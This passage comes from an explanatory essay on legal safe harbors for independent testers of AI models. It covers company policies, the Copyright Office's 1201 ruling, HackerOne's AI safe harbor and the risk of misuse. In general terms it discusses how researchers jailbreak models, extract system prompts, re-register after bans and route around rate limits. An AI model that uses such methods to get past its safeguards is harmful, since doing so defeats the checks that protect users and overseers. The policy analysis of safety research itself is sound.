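Alternatively, universities and nonprofits could decide who gets access and take responsibility for any misuse of their API keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as a similar intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

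Both versions favor people with an institutional affiliation. The paper lists Southen without one, so the process he helped propose might not have protected his own accounts. The process also would not help a customer who gets a harmful answer by chance and tries a few more prompts to see whether it recurs, because she would not have registered. The legal safe harbor is broader because it depends on how people behave rather than who they are.

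A company also cannot promise that nobody will prosecute a researcher. In some places it is a crime to knowingly generate certain images, even to test whether a model will produce them. Longpre and colleagues asked governments to issue guidance on such tests and, where appropriate, protect them by law.

### What companies allowed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers. This is what they found in early 2024:

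| Company | Protection for testing how a model behaves | Appeal after a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbor for "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", with unclear limits | Yes |
| Anthropic | None; its safe harbor covered only security research | None found |
| Meta | Only for security and privacy flaws, such as leaks of Llama 2's training data | None found |
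| Google | None | None found |
| Cohere | Allowed adversarial tests if researchers reported harmful results, but made no explicit legal promise | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

OpenAI widened its safe harbor in January 2024 after reading a draft of the proposal, so the campaign had some effect before publication. Midjourney had an appeals process but still banned Southen repeatedly, so having one did not guarantee much. When the paper came out, its main authors also published an open letter asking companies for both protections. They announced the letter on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University.

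The comparison covers models that their makers replaced long ago, and it does not include xAI. Researchers should check the current rules before testing any company's models, including Google's and Meta's.

### Newer rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty program for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The program excluded "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. According to Infosecurity Magazine, jailbreaks that produce only rude language or easily found information do not count.

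OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The researcher who asked for threats might be able to show harm, but she would struggle to identify such steps, because a model's tendency to refuse less often for one group appears only across hundreds of answers and she may not know how to correct it.

A bounty program's scope determines which findings the company will pay for, but researchers also need to know whether they are allowed to look for problems that earn no bounty. A safe harbor addresses that question.

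Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers security vulnerabilities. In at least one version of its bug bounty rules on HackerOne, the company put jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers out of scope but gave an email address for reporting them. It kept "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith, but said it would generally presume good faith from anyone who followed the rules. That version is undated, so the wording may have changed.

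Anthropic also expects security researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists, according to CyberScoop. This rule is sensible for a leaking database, where a single record can prove the flaw, but it would be a poor fit for research on bias, because a careful study needs many answers from the model. Researchers must also not tell anyone else about a flaw without notice from Anthropic. The company says it supports their right to disclose flaws and asks only to coordinate the timing.

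### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

The copyright exemption for security research does not clearly cover research on bias. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption to let people bypass technical locks to study bias in generative AI models. Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies for legal protection of security research, asked the office to broaden the proposed exemption to "trustworthiness" research, including research on discrimination, copyright infringement and toxic language. Organizations that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that this purpose had no limit.

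The U.S. Copyright Office narrowed the request to AI systems that people use online, because nearly all the evidence concerned those. It thought the research would probably count as fair use, but it recommended refusing the exemption because it found that section 1201 was not what was stopping the researchers. The companies controlled their own services and could shut people out regardless of the copyright rules. The office quoted Longpre and colleagues' own remark that legal safe harbors "do not prevent account suspensions".

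It then considered the techniques that researchers said they used:

- **New accounts.** A login is a technical lock, but someone who signs up again after a ban and enters a valid password has not bypassed it. Breaking into an account would be different.
- **Rate limits.** Companies cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A program that slows down to stay under the cap is complying with it. Switching internet addresses to avoid the cap did not appear to be circumvention either, though the office had little evidence on this.
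- **Jailbreak prompts.** A model's safeguards do not ask for a key or password, and countless prompts get through them. As far as the office could tell, the system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other.

The exemption's supporters also had not named any research that someone gave up because of section 1201. The office found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened Southen with a claim under that section. It worried that granting the exemption could do harm by implying that similar research not covered by an exemption was illegal.

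The Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog reported that Suzy Wilson, an official at the office, said the refusal was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, which was "simply not within the scope of 1201".

For many testers, the Copyright Office's refusal was nearly as useful as an exemption. If a company threatens to sue a researcher under section 1201 for using jailbreak prompts, her lawyer can reply that the Office does not think the law applies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the decision for this reason. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the Center's analysis, had argued for the exemption on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council, which gave him a reason to present the refusal favorably, but he described the Office's reasoning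 accurately.

The Copyright Office based its conclusions on limited evidence and worded them cautiously, so a researcher's lawyer could not promise that a judge would agree with them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the office on these exemptions, supported the exemption but disagreed with the office about one kind of jailbreak. Developers often give a model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and train it not to reveal them. The agency thought that tricking a model into revealing them would be circumvention.

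The decision also does not help someone who has to decrypt software. A researcher who broke the encryption on the AI model built into a phone she had bought could rely on the security exemption if she were looking for security flaws, but probably not if she were looking for racial bias.

### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) offered its customers a standard safe harbor for AI research. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith research on its AI systems as authorized, take no legal action, make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and support researchers if others bring claims against them. Many bug bounty programs leave out tests for unintended outputs and for ways around a model's safety measures, but the safe harbor covers both.

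HackerOne adopted Longpre and colleagues' main principle about good faith. It says companies should not decide on their own whether a researcher acted in good faith, and may not withdraw protection after the research is done. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. HackerOne did not name anyone to settle disputes that remain, so the researcher may still end up in court.

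HackerOne requires researchers to use their findings mainly to promote the security or safety of the AI system or its users, which may exclude some research on bias. If an employer uses a model to sort job applications, the user is the employer, not the applicants whom the model treats unfairly. A researcher could argue that fair treatment is part of a system's safety, but that relies on a broad reading of "safety."

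Companies can apply the safe harbor only to systems they own or control. A shop whose customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model can authorize tests of the chatbot but not the model behind it. Adopting the safe harbor also does not change the scope of a bounty program, so a company could display HackerOne's badge and still keep its most important model out of scope. HackerOne did not mention account suspensions in its announcement. An exception to the terms of service would weaken the usual reason for suspending an account, but it offers less protection than the technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

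HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Its press release named no company that had opted in. The release ended with a list of customers, including Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs, but a company can be a customer without adopting the AI safe harbor. To find out whether a company has adopted it, a researcher has to look for the badge on the program's page.

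### Invited and uninvited testers

AI companies already invite some outsiders to test their models. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects applicants for a network of red teamers and assigns them to projects as it sees fit, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI's separate program on biological risks requires accepted participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across a set of harmful biological questions. It gives the questions only to accepted participants and decides at its own discretion which answers qualify.

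Secrecy makes sense in programs like these, because publishing a way to get a model to give instructions for a biological weapon could lead to deaths. Invited testers may also get access that ordinary customers don't have. But the company chooses the testers and what they study, and it can restrict what they publish, as it could under the arrangement Voatz recommended to the Supreme Court for voting apps. Longpre and colleagues also reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programs.

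In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. These evaluators could learn things about a model that nobody could discover by prompting a public chatbot. But the pledges do not protect people the companies did not choose. The researcher who asked for threats would still be in the same position, even if an embedded evaluator were studying the same question.

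### Misuse passed off as research

The main objection to a safe harbor is that people with bad intentions will claim to be researchers. A company sees only the requests, and a researcher testing how often a model will write threats enters much the same requests as someone who plans to send them.

Proving a flaw without causing harm is harder with AI models than with most websites. A security researcher can often demonstrate a software flaw harmlessly, by reading one record or making a program open a calculator. But someone who gets a model to write working instructions for a weapon has those instructions, even if they report the jailbreak. Companies also worry about their trade secrets. HackerOne lists copying an AI system to build a competing product as an example of conduct that may not be in good faith.

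Longpre and colleagues answered that their safe harbor protects only people who obey the law and follow the disclosure rules, which can be checked afterwards. A criminal who called himself a researcher could still face a lawsuit or prosecution. This answers the objection to the legal safe harbor well, because a company loses little by waiting to sue until it knows the facts.

If a company investigates a researcher's account without suspending it, the company cannot take back what the model writes in the meantime. Registering studies in advance reduces this risk, because staff can compare the researcher's requests with her plan and call her institution if something looks wrong. A student who registered a study of insults and then asked about nerve gas would quickly stand out. But someone could register a plausible plan and misuse the answers, and checking plans takes staff. Longpre and colleagues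 suspected that some companies already had a backlog of applications to their research programs.

The danger also varies widely by topic. A company could reasonably require advance approval for research on weapons but let anyone study bias, insults or false answers, because someone who lied about doing research would get little from the model that they could not write themselves. Longpre and colleagues did not work out such a division. They acknowledged that their proposal needed more engagement with counterarguments and more evidence about its effects.

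### Bans without a court

An AI company can stop a tester's work itself, whereas the MBTA had to persuade a judge to stop the MIT students from sharing details, and Modern Solution had to persuade the police and prosecutors. An AI company does not need to show $5,000 in losses or prove that the tester lacked authorization, and narrowing the CFAA would not change its ability to stop her.

An account ban is also much milder than what the people in those cases faced. Nobody searches the tester's home, and she does not need to pay a lawyer. She may be able to sign up again, as Southen did twice, although this costs money and some companies block a banned user's email address and credit card. Calling both a ban and a prosecution "chilling effects" can hide how different they are. A ban matters most to someone whose research depends entirely on one company's model.

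There is little evidence on how often AI companies suspend researchers for testing their models. Most of the known suspensions come from Longpre and colleagues, who were arguing for a safe harbor and could not publish the details. They named no independent tester whom an AI company had sued over an evaluation. The U.S. Copyright Office listed several studies in which researchers jailbroke commercial models without apparent trouble. Those studies are not a fair sample either, because researchers who lost their accounts early may have had nothing to publish.

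Companies could provide better figures than researchers can. They know how many accounts they close for breaking the usage policy, how many of the owners appeal and say they were doing research, and how many get their accounts back. If researchers registered in advance, a company could also report how many registered accounts it had suspended and why.

Some advocates want governments to protect AI safety research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. In a brief, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI policy and research, called a safe harbor a top priority for policymakers. A law could stop companies from suing good-faith testers, much as Portugal's decree protects them from criminal punishment. Protecting testers' accounts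 would take a more demanding law, because a company would have to keep serving a customer it wanted to remove, and someone would have to decide quickly whether the customer was really doing research.
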